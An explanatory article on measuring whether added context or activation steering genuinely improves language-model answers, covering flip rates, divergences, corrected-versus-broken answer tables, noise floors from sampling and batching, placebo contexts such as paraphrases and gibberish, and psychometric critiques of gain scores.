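# Does changing a model's output prove that added context improved it?

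## What is the difference between a changed answer and a better one?

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come after its input, which engineers call its context. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) counts everything from simple instructions to external knowledge bases as context, and *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists examples, tool definitions, retrieved evidence, memory and the earlier turns of a conversation. Added context is any text in the input besides the task itself. People add it because they expect better answers, and they usually test this by asking the same model the same question with and without it. The run without it is the baseline.

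Activation steering can also change a model's behaviour, without changing its input. It adds a vector to the model's activations, the arrays of numbers computed between input and output, while the model runs. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) represents the steered activation as h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is its strength.

Added context can make a model's answers much better or make them worse, so measuring only how much the answers changed doesn't show whether they improved. In *CUE-R* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters got 58% of 200 questions right with retrieved documents and 22% without them. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where retrieved context lowered the score on a health benchmark by 0.01 with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 with a 33-billion-parameter one.

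Someone who sees a large difference between two runs and concludes that the added context worked is claiming that the output changed, that it got better, and that the content of the addition made it better, rather than its length, its layout or luck. Each claim is harder to show than the one before. Showing a change takes only two outputs. Showing an improvement also takes a standard of quality, such as an answer key, and a grade for both outputs. Showing that the content caused the improvement takes another run with a placebo context, which is added text of the same length and form without the useful part.

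### Measuring change

A divergence is any number that expresses how far two outputs differ without regard to which is better. The simplest is the flip rate:

flip rate = questions on which the final answer differs ÷ all questions

If a model answers A, C, B, D to four questions at baseline and A, B, B, D with added context, one answer in four has flipped, so the flip rate is 25%. Research on classifiers calls the same measure churn, as in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024). *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), a study of compressed models, counts only changes between right and wrong answers, not changes from one wrong answer to another. Including wrong-to-wrong changes would have raised its figures by 43% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The wider count is the natural one for measuring how much added context disturbs a model's answers.

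Flips register only the answer that came out on top. Underneath it lies a probability for each option, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence compares those. With P(k) for the probability of option k at baseline and Q(k) for its probability with the addition,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) × log₂( P(k) / Q(k) )

where the sum runs over the options. Take a question with two options. At baseline the model gives A 80% and B 20%; with added context it gives A 40% and B 60%. The sum is 0.8 × log₂(2) + 0.2 × log₂(1/3), or about 0.48. Swapping P and Q gives 0.55, so the order matters, and the value has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gets rid of both inconveniences by comparing each distribution with their average M, which here gives A 60% and B 40%:

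JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

That comes to about 0.12, in either order, and it can never exceed 1.

A model's probabilities can shift without changing its answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "yes" that drops from 95% to 85% but is still the answer. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) treats this as a chain in which a shift in probabilities sometimes changes which token (word or piece of a word) the model produces, and a changed token sometimes leads to a different answer.

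For free text, people often compare the wording. One text distance is the share of distinct words across two texts that appear in only one of them. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" have five distinct words between them and share three, so the distance is 0.4. An embedding distance represents each text as a vector meant to capture its meaning, then subtracts the cosine of the angle between the vectors from one. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the distance is again 0.4. Wording is an especially poor guide to correctness. The word distance between "The capital is Canberra" and the equally correct reply "Canberra" is 0.75, nearly twice the distance to the wrong answer, "The capital is Sydney". Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that switching a caching feature of the serving software on or off changed the text of 34 to 47%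 of answers to school maths problems, depending on the model, but moved average accuracy by less than a point.

None of these measures shows whether a change was an improvement. In the two-option example, the answer went from A to B, which corrected a mistake if B is right and introduced one if A is right. The flip, the 0.48 and the 0.12 are identical in both cases because the formulas don't use the right answer. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, note that churn can be computed on unlabelled data. This makes it useful for monitoring a system on a small budget, but it also means that churn can't show which answers are correct.

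Taking the absolute value of a change also hides whether it was an improvement. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, estimate how often a model succeeds on each question with and without irrelevant text, and they report both the average change and the average absolute change. If success rises from 30% to 70% on one question and falls from 70% to 30% on another, each counts as 40 points in the average absolute change, but the two cancel in the average change.

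### Sorting the changes

With an answer key, one can sort every question by whether the model was right at baseline and whether it was right with the added context. Verma calls the resulting table the paired transition matrix and recommends reporting all four cells: right–right, right–wrong, wrong–right and wrong–wrong.

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of two of the cells. In the paper, a model drafts an answer without documents, then revises it using retrieved passages. Asked who wrote the song "Going to Kansas City", the model drafted Charlie Christian. A passage about the song named Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller, and the model correctly changed its answer to them. Asked for the second wife of Henry VIII, the model correctly drafted Anne Boleyn. The top passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its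 answer to Anne of Cleves. Both changes count as flips, but the first is a corrected answer and the second a broken one.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 120 right at baseline. With added context, 22 of its wrong answers become right and 16 of its right answers become wrong. Another 12 change from one wrong answer to another.

| | Right with context | Wrong with context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
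| **Right at baseline** | 104 | 16 (broken) | 120 |
| **Wrong at baseline** | 22 (corrected) | 58 (12 of them changed) | 80 |
| **Total** | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The flip rate is (22 + 16 + 12) ÷ 200, or 25%. Accuracy moves much less, from 120 out of 200 (60%) to 126 out of 200 (63%). A question can only enter the right-hand tally through a correction and only leave it through a breakage, so

new accuracy = old accuracy + corrected − broken

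which here reads 60% + 11% − 8% = 63%. The difference between the corrected and the broken share is the net gain, 3 points in this case. (Whether 22 against 16 is more than luck is a matter for a significance test.) Of the 50 changed answers, only 22 are improvements. Somebody who picks a changed answer at random and calls it better will be wrong more often than right, even though the score did go up.

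Corrected and broken answers can be counted the same way in real data, for both revision and steering. In one set-up that Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tested on 25,870 questions, revision corrected 9.32% of the drafts and turned 3.05% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 47.38% to 53.65%. *Label-free steering* (2026) reports that, on 448 questions, steering corrected 77 answers and turned 47 from right to wrong. Another 203 were wrong with and without steering, and the remaining 121 were right both times. The net gain was 30 questions, or 6.7 percentage points.

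The net gain doesn't show how many wrong answers a system corrected and how many right answers it broke. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues imagine two systems that each add 3 points. One corrects 3% of the answers and breaks none, so there is no reason to limit its use. The other corrects 13% but breaks 10%, so it would be worth some effort to learn which questions it breaks.

Changes from one wrong answer to another (the wrong–wrong cell) don't affect accuracy, but they may matter to a user. *Label-free steering* gives an example from 1,000 visual maths problems, 49 of which ask for the age gap between two people in a photograph. The baseline model got all 49 wrong, mostly by replying that it could not determine the gap. The steered model answered 0 every time and was right once, after falsely claiming that the two people were the same person. Measured by accuracy, steering corrected one answer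 and made no correct answers wrong, though most people would have preferred the refusals.

### How much a flip rate can establish

An output has to change to improve. If every final answer stays the same, the corrected and broken shares are both zero and accuracy cannot change. A flip rate near zero therefore rules out any large gain in accuracy. An output can still improve while its final answer stays the same, for example if the explanation becomes clearer, but then its text has changed.

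A high flip rate rules out very little. Write F for the flip rate, b for the broken share and w for the share that went from one wrong answer to another. The corrected share is whatever remains, F − b − w, and so

net gain = F − 2b − w

In the example, that is 25 − 16 − 6 = 3. The net gain equals the flip rate F only if every flip is a correction, and −F only if every flip is a breakage. A model with 60% baseline accuracy and a 25% flip rate could therefore end up anywhere between 35% and 85%.

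Accuracy is no better a guide to flips. Cormier and colleagues calculate that when a two-label classifier's accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, its churn, the share of answers that changed, can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 1%, every change is a correction, while at 19% the new version fixes all of the old one's errors and makes new ones on 9% of the data. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) describe two image classifiers of the same design that differed only in their random starting values. Both scored 78.3%, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images.

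Added context can change many of a language model's predictions while barely changing its accuracy. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) inserted an explanation from a larger model into exam questions, trying one position in the text at a time. With one 7-billion-parameter model, this changed the prediction at 19.1% of the positions and shifted accuracy by 0.1 points. A reader could conclude that the intervention was powerful from the flip rate alone, or that it did nothing from the accuracy alone.

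### Crediting the content

Even if the net gain is real, the added text changed the prompt's length, layout and wording as well as its content. Yang and colleagues call any such edit a compound treatment, because the intended change comes bundled with its wording. When they swapped the patient's gender in medical exam questions, 14.9% of the answers flipped, but paraphrasing a sentence flipped 14.1%. The gender swap therefore had an effect close to the noise floor, the amount of divergence found when nothing relevant has changed.

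A rise in accuracy doesn't show that the added content helped, either, unless it is compared with the effect of adding blank spaces. The smallest model that Yu and colleagues tested, with one billion parameters, answered 21.2% of medical exam questions correctly at baseline and 25.3% with a larger model's explanations. Blank spaces in the same positions raised its accuracy to 24.7%, so most of the gain didn't depend on what the explanations said. A model with 27 billion parameters scored 67.0% at baseline, 67.7% with blanks and 73.9% with explanations, so most of its gain seems to have come from the content.

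Some placebos match the added context more closely than blank spaces do. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) tested an agent on 100 household tasks in a text-based simulator. The agent succeeded on 75% of them with the facts and skills that the system had selected, and on 58% with randomly chosen records of the same types and roughly the same length. Quantity and format were about equal, so the 17-point difference came from the selection. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) compares the gain from a stored memory on tasks whose answer the memory contains with the gain on matched control tasks. As a further check, it pads all versions of a memory to the same length.

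Without a placebo test, logs can still cast doubt on a claim that added context improved an answer. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, gave a coding agent access to several memory systems and ran it four times on each of 500 tasks with each system, and four times without any. In 71 runs, the agent with memory solved a task that all four baseline runs had failed. An AI judge reviewed the logs and found that in 64 of these runs, the kind people cite as proof that memory works, the agent had not acted on any memory entry. Overall, the changes with memory were also close to the variation between baseline runs. On average, a run with memory solved 17 to 20 tasks that a baseline run failed and failed 15 to 21 that it solved, while two baseline runs differed from each other by about 18 in each direction.

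### When the behaviour is the goal

An exception is when the change itself is the goal, as when someone adds an instruction to answer in French or a page of house style. If the replies switch from English to French, the instruction has worked, and no answer key is needed to show it. A lot of steering also aims for a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a steering vector as a direction that shifts outputs towards a targeted behaviour, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) counts an intervention as successful when it produces the desired behavioural change, and *Context is All You Need* (2026) targets the tone of a text.

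The outcome to measure is movement towards the target, which can be positive or negative. Suppose the added context is meant to make a model reply in French instead of English. A model that switches to German may diverge from its baseline just as much as one that switches to French, so the right measure is the share of replies in French before and after adding the context.

We also need to know what caused the change, and *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) shows how to test this. At baseline, the model followed the supplied context on 46.7% of 137 items. Steering along the chosen direction raised this to 58.4%, while matched random directions left it at 45.3%, so the increase depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the activations. This is good evidence that the steering made the model follow context more often, but when the context is wrong,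 that leads to more errors. Showing that the steered answers are also more accurate would require counting how many answers the steering corrected and how many it broke.

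## How much do a model's answers change when nothing useful is added?

Any count of answers that became right or wrong after context was added includes some that would have changed anyway. A model that answers the same questions twice, with nothing added, will change a few of its answers. Rewording the questions changes more, and so can putting gibberish in front of them. Comparing a baseline run with an added-context run mixes these effects with the effect of the content, because the second run also has new random draws, a longer input and different words. The noise floor, or the amount of change to expect without useful content, depends on which of these effects it includes.

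### Random draws

To produce each token, a language model computes a probability for every candidate and then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the draw follows the computed probabilities, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token.

With random draws, a model has no single answer to a question, only a rate at which it gets the question right. Call that rate p. Two identical runs disagree if the first is right and the second wrong, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. So

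chance of a changed verdict = 2p(1 − p)

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent runs on the same prompt will differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% at p = 0.5 and 18% at p = 0.9. It is zero only for questions that the model always or never gets right.

If p is the model's chance of getting a question right on any run, the expected share of verdicts that change between two runs is the average of 2p(1 − p) across the questions. The accuracy score alone doesn't determine this share. Suppose two models both score 70%. One gets the same 70% of questions right every time, so its verdicts never change. The other has a 70% chance of getting each question right, so on average 42% of its verdicts change from one run to the next.

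Corrections and breakages are equally likely here, so the expected net gain is zero, as it should be. The flip rate can't average zero, because a flip counts the same in either direction and there are no negative flips to cancel it. Every unsigned measure has this problem. If the difference between two measurements follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected absolute difference is

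σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ

If a model has a probability p = 0.5 of answering a question correctly and answers it 20 times in each of two identical conditions, the two measured success rates will differ by about 12.6 percentage points on average. Each rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/20, and the difference between them has twice that variance, which gives a standard deviation of 0.158. Somebody who ignores the sign of the difference will therefore report, on average, an effect of that size where there is none. Running each condition 80 times only halves the average difference.

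Recent models still vary this much on practical work. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports ten runs of each of 26 prompts with four Claude models. On average, a prompt's most common security verdict came up in about four runs out of five, and about 8 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict every time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of real software bugs. The score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. People regularly publish improvements of 2 or 3 points on such benchmarks, but a lucky run can produce a gain of that size without any change to the agent.

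### Rounding errors

Temperature 0 removes the random draws, but outputs often still differ because computers round, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how this rounding affects a model's text. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and fast software orders its additions to suit the shape of the calculation. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on what else is in the batch. Usually this has no visible effect, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the text continues from a different word.

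A model's wording can change even when its input doesn't. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature 0, and 1,000 identical texts after switching to software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that exact repeats at temperature 0 differed about a quarter of the time for one commercial model and less than a tenth of the time for a small open one.

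Verdicts can change too. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, wanted to know whether a model improves by training on its own answers. As a control, they ran an untrained model with 8 billion parameters through the same evaluation twice, at temperature 0, on 200 competition maths problems. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Had there been any training in between, this would have looked like evidence that it destroyed more ability than it created. (A fair coin tossed 15 times gives a split at least as uneven as 9 to 6 about 61% of the time.)

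They then tested whether batching caused the changes. Between two runs, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed when 64 requests were in progress at once, and 4 changed when requests were sent one at a time. Batching therefore explains most of the changes, but apparently not all. The rest may have come from other customers' requests sharing the hardware, since the model ran on a hosted service, or from somewhere deeper in the system.

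More careful decoding can't fully fix this, so Xu and colleagues replaced the single answer with a success rate over 128 random samples per problem. They set a buffer between 41% and 59% so that random variation rarely changes a problem's status. On the same 200 problems, breakages fell from nine to one and corrections from six to none. The gap was wider on a set of 1,163 problems, which they chose to include many that the model solves only some of the time. In that set, 18.9% of problems changed status when judged by a single answer and 0.8% when judged by the success rate. This fits the formula above, in which the floor is highest when p is near one half.

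Estimates of the floor, the gain a model appears to make without any training, can be too low. Some researchers credit training with a new ability if a model solves a problem at least once in 128 attempts after failing all 128 attempts before training. By that rule, an untrained model "gained" 7 of 25 hard contest problems between two evaluations. It had solved each of the seven only once, so requiring two correct answers lowered the floor to zero in that comparison. But Xu and colleagues had evaluated the untrained model 11 times, which allowed 110 such comparisons, and across those the stricter rule still gave a floor of 5.8%. One of their self-trained models scored 4.8%, which is below that floor but would have looked like a small real gain against a floor of zero. They conclude that four evaluations of the baseline are too few to estimate this particular floor reliably and that about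 nine are enough.

#### A cache that should only affect speed

Verma switched prefix caching on and off. When several prompts begin the same way, this feature stores the calculations for the shared opening and reuses them, without adding information to the prompt or removing any. Verma tested each of three models on five separate sets of 200 school maths problems. The figures are averages over the five sets.

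| Model | Texts that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

Only 2 to 5% of the verdicts changed, and about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Verma also swapped the program that computes attention, a central step in these models, for another that does the same mathematics. This changed 39 to 55% of the texts across three model families, while repeat runs of one model with the same program differed less than 1% of the time. So if a baseline and a test run come from different server set-ups, half their texts may differ even with no added context.

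In other measurements on school maths, a similarly small share of verdicts changed on a rerun. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that rerunning four models at temperature 0 on 6,596 versions of 902 questions changed 1.2 to 2.3% of the outcomes, about evenly in both directions. Using another model as the grader adds some variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a model judge at temperature 0 contradicted its own earlier verdict about 5% of the time.

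### Different words, same question

Rerunning an identical prompt gives the lowest possible baseline for how much a model's answers change. That baseline is too low for most claims about context, because adding context changes the prompt. A fairer comparison also changes the prompt but keeps the question the same.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on original and reworded versions of questions from four sets. A language model produced the rewordings, and the researchers discarded any that stayed too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks for identical meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed 92 to 98% of the time that both versions asked the same thing. Overall accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but in the worst case more than a fifth of the questions got a different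 grade. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% on the original wording and 52.7% when its most common result across the wordings counted, but 16.5% of the questions had changed between correct, incorrect and not attempted.

Rewording a question can shift a model's average score in one direction as well as add random variation. On school maths, all 13 models scored lower across the different wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. If an added instruction also rewords the question, the drop from rewording may hide a real benefit of a few points.

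The rate at which one model's answers change when nothing useful is added can't serve as a baseline for another model. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports that flip rates under harmless rewording varied elevenfold between medical image-and-text models on the same benchmark. Changing how a question framed the presence or absence of a finding caused the most flips, and replacing single words caused the fewest.

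#### Why an edit can't change only one thing

Because models are this sensitive to wording, any edit to a prompt is what Yang and colleagues call a compound treatment. Suppose someone wants to know whether a patient's gender affects a model's diagnosis. They could swap the pronouns, change "man" to "woman", or add a line stating the patient's sex. If each edit changes the model's answers by a different amount, "the effect of gender" has no single value. The experiment measures the combined effect of gender and the wording used to convey it.

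One response to this from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, is to refine the edit until its exact form no longer matters, but the form might always matter to a language model. Yang and colleagues instead test whether the edit of interest has a larger effect than an edit of the same size that preserves the meaning. The sizes have to match because heavier rewording can flip more answers on its own. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded tokens in medical cases from 5% to 60%, the share of flipped answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%.

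The comparison of gender swaps with paraphrases (14.9% against 14.1% of answers flipped) used an 8-billion-parameter model and 919 diagnosis questions, filtered to exclude cases where gender matters clinically. The difference was well within chance. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the gender swap flipped 7.4% of answers and paraphrasing flipped 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The larger model's answers changed less often overall, and this lower baseline made a small effect easier to detect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that gender never affects these models' answers, as the first result alone would suggest.

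The researchers also reanalysed MedPerturb, an earlier study that reported that models are sensitive to gender and writing style in medical cases. They asked two models three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 cases, such as whether the patient could manage at home. They tested four edits to the cases: swapping gender, removing it, adding hesitant language and adding colourful language. With five measures of change for each combination of question, edit and model, there were 120 tests. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a larger effect than paraphrasing in only five. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model.

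The choice of baseline made a large difference. In 14 of that experiment's 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the unedited prompt did. In 12 of those 14, the edit did not change the answers more than paraphrasing did. The two tests use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not explain all 12, but comparing only with reruns would probably have overcounted the real effects.

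To check that such a strict test could detect an effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 points above the paraphrase floor. The researchers also tested for a subtler bias in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses from a dataset called Bias-in-Bios. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 38%. This signed measure showed a clear effect, but the flip rate rose less than one point above the floor because the models were so sure of most answers.

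The method's main limit, which its designers acknowledge, is that it measures how sensitive answers are to a change, not whether they should be. Some diagnoses, for example, should depend on the patient's sex. Likewise, added context that changes answers by more than the paraphrase floor has had an effect beyond what its wording would explain, but it may have made the answers worse. If the change doesn't exceed the floor, that is only weak evidence that the context had no effect, especially with only 100 cases. If some paraphrases accidentally alter the meaning, they raise the floor and make the test too strict.

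### Ten thousand tokens of gibberish

Added context can make a prompt hundreds of times longer, unlike paraphrasing, which barely changes its length. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of extra length that carries no information. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, removed any that resembled common English words, and joined the rest into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They placed these texts before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions), and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Eight models answered up to 500 questions per benchmark, with each question asked 20 times without the gibberish and twice with each of the ten texts.

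For each question i, they computed the change in the success rate:

Δᵢ = average success rate with the ten texts − success rate without them

Two measures summarise these changes. Instability is the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions. Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the 10% of questions with the largest falls. Both are above zero even if the gibberish does nothing, because instability ignores the sign of each change and worst-tail degradation includes only the worst cases.

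Zhang and colleagues estimated how far noise alone would push the two measures above zero by using a bootstrap, which simulates new experiments by drawing repeatedly from data already collected. They drew answers only from the runs without gibberish, labelled one group "baseline" and ten others "context", and computed both measures. Any change they found was noise, because every answer came from the same condition. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the real figures. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the observed instability was 6.7 points and the noise floor was 2.1, which leaves 4.6. The worst tenth of the questions fell by 36.8 points, or 26.2 after subtracting 10.6 for noise. The researchers acknowledge that subtraction is only a rough correction. Where gibberish has a large effect on a question, random noise adds little to its absolute change, so subtracting the whole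 floor removes too much.

The average score changed by 2 points or less in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but scores on some individual questions changed much more. GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro was unchanged to one decimal place, yet its corrected instability was 4.3 points and its score on the worst tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. The largest fall in the worst tenth was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, where the average fell by only 3.0.

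Some of the corrections look as if helpful context caused them, even though the added text was gibberish. One question asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss on a saw that costs $13 directly and $10 in overhead. GPT-5.4 first added the two and answered $23, but when gibberish came before the question, it correctly left out the overhead and answered $13. If the added text had been a page of economics, a person who saw only this question would surely have credited the page. On another question, the model correctly named Liverpool as runner-up in a football group, but changed its answer to Napoli, which was wrong, when the gibberish came first.

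The gibberish consistently helped a model with some questions and hurt it on others, so these changes aren't just leftover randomness. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's runs on MMLU-Pro into random halves, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average. Between different models, the average correlation was 0.00, so knowing which questions change for one model doesn't help predict which will change for another.

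The length of the text also affected which questions changed. Ten tokens of gibberish were enough to cause some instability, but for GPT-5.4 the changes they caused had almost no correlation (0.08) with those caused by 10,000 tokens. A short placebo is therefore a poor control for a long document. Letting a model reason before it answers makes it steadier. When GPT-4.1 had to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. But even at a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did much worse on some questions when the gibberish came first.

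#### When gibberish raises the score

The one exception to the stable averages was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, which scored 57.2% without the gibberish and 8.5 points higher with it. The texts contained no chemistry, physics or biology, and the gain is an average over ten texts, so one lucky text can't explain it. It was the largest of the 32 average changes, so gains of this size are probably uncommon, but nobody could have predicted which model and benchmark would produce it.

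Irrelevant text can push answers in a consistent direction in other settings too. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that adding text unrelated to an image usually made models answer "yes" less often to questions about the image. This mostly lowered their accuracy, but it could raise it on a test where the right answer is usually "no".

The Gemini result shows that even a large, repeatable gain needs a placebo test. Suppose someone gives that model 10,000 tokens of retrieved science papers and its score rises by 10 points. If gibberish of the same length raises it by 8.5 points, the papers' content accounts for about 1.5. A before-and-after comparison can also miss a benefit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA when the gibberish came first, so if documents of that length left its score unchanged, their content would have contributed about 5.9 points.

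Both sums assume that real documents disturb a model as much as gibberish does, which is only roughly true. When Zhang and colleagues tried random web pages, random tokens and unrelated earlier questions instead, the changes on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of only 0.37 between types of text. Real but irrelevant documents with the same format and length would be a better placebo for retrieved documents than random letters.

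## Why have psychologists distrusted scores made by subtracting before from after?

Measuring the effect of added context means subtracting one noisy measurement from another. Psychologists have long done the same with people. They test a class, teach it something, test it again and subtract the first score from the second. The result is called a difference score, or gain score. By 1970 many specialists in mental testing thought such scores had little value, because subtraction cancels most of what the two scores have in common, including most of the pupil's ability, but keeps the errors of both.

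### True scores and error

The reasoning comes from classical test theory, which treats every observed score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average that the person would get over many independent repetitions of the same test. The error is the distance between one result and that average, and it may come from lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep or a kind examiner. The theory assumes that errors average zero and have no correlation with true scores. The variance of the observed scores (the square of their standard deviation) is then the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors, and

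reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Suppose a class's scores have a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from real differences between pupils and 20 from error. The reliability of the scores is then 0.8.

Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, describe reliability as the relative consistency of scores. If a class of much more similar pupils takes the same test, and their true scores have a variance of only 20, the error variance is still 20, so the reliability drops to 0.5, although no pupil's score has become less accurate. Reliability measures how well the scores distinguish these particular pupils from one another, not how close each score is to the truth. Much of the later quarrel about gain scores came from confusing the two.

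### What subtraction does to reliability

Now the first class takes a second test after a month of lessons. It also has a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.8, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6. If the errors on the two tests are unrelated, the correlation must come entirely from the true scores. The covariance, which measures how far the scores vary together, is 0.6 × 100 = 60, both for the observed scores and for the true ones. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so

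variance of true gains = 80 + 80 − 2 × 60 = 40

variance of observed gains = 100 + 100 − 2 × 60 = 80

The reliability of the gains is 40 ÷ 80, or 0.50, so half of their variance is error, even though both tests are fairly reliable. Subtracting the scores cancelled most of the true variance but kept the full 20 points of error variance from each test.

With r for the correlation between the tests, the same steps give a general formula for two tests of equal variance:

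reliability of the difference = (mean reliability − r) ÷ (1 − r)

For the class, whose tests correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the difference is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.50. It would rise to 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 0.71, if the tests correlated at only 0.3, fall to 0.20 if they correlated at 0.75, and reach zero at 0.8.

Anyone who wants to measure progress in spelling will choose two tests that both measure spelling. But the more closely the tests measure the same thing, the more highly their scores correlate, and the less reliable the difference between them becomes. In the extreme case, where the correlation is 0.8, the true scores keep the same order and spacing on both tests, so every pupil has gained the same amount and only error makes one pupil's gain look larger than another's.

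### Cronbach and Furby's objections

The best-known criticism of gain scores is Cronbach and Furby's *How We Should Measure "Change"* (1970), which objects to raw gains mainly because they depend systematically on random error. Suppose a pupil's true score is 50 both before and after the lessons. She has a bad day and gets 43 on the first test, then has an ordinary day and gets 50 on the second. Her measured gain is 7 points, all of it error. Bad luck on the first test always adds to the gain, so ranking pupils by raw gain favours those who started low, which is a form of regression to the mean.

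Cronbach and Furby spend much of the paper on better ways to estimate an individual's true gain. The basic method, which they take from the psychometrician Frederic Lord, pulls extreme gains back towards the average. In the class above, where the difference has a reliability of 0.5, it pulls each gain halfway. If the average gain is 5 points and one pupil gained 20, the best estimate of that pupil's true gain is 12.5. The method uses the second test to help estimate how good the pupil was at the time of the first, because among pupils with the same first score, those who later do well were probably a little better than that score suggested.

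After improving the formulas for gain scores, Cronbach and Furby advise against using them in most cases, calling the scores "rarely useful, no matter how they may be adjusted or refined". They list four purposes for calculating gains: to serve as the outcome of an experiment, to find out what kinds of people learn fastest, to pick out individuals for special attention, and to measure a psychological trait. An example of a trait measure is how much people slow down in the Stroop test when a colour word is printed in ink of a different colour. Cronbach and Furby accept a kind of gain score only for picking out individuals, and even then they would look for people whose second score is far from what all the earlier information predicted. A plain difference used to measure a trait gives the first score a weight of exactly minus one, and they see little reason to think this is the right weight.

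People evaluate language models for the same purposes. They may want to know whether retrieved documents help at all, what kinds of questions the documents help with, which answers they improved, or how well a model uses documents in general. Subtracting the baseline works better for some of these purposes than for others.

#### Adjusting instead of subtracting

For a randomized experiment, Cronbach and Furby recommend using the second score as the outcome and the first as a covariate. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns pupils to new or old lessons. An analysis of covariance predicts each pupil's second score from the first, then compares how far the two groups are above or below the prediction. Subtraction is a cruder version of this because it assumes that each extra point on the first test goes with one extra point on the second. In the class above, an extra point goes with only 0.6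 of a point on the second test.

The choice affects how much unexplained variation is left to obscure the effect of the lessons. For tests with a variance of 100, the formulas give:

| Correlation between tests | Second score alone | Second minus first | Second adjusted for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 19 |

When first and second scores correlate at only 0.3, subtracting the first score is worse than ignoring it, but at 0.9 subtraction does almost as well as adjusting for the first score by regression. Cronbach and Furby warn that if the line relating second scores to first scores is steeper in one group than in the other, the benefit depends on where a pupil started. A single average effect then means little, so they would report both lines.

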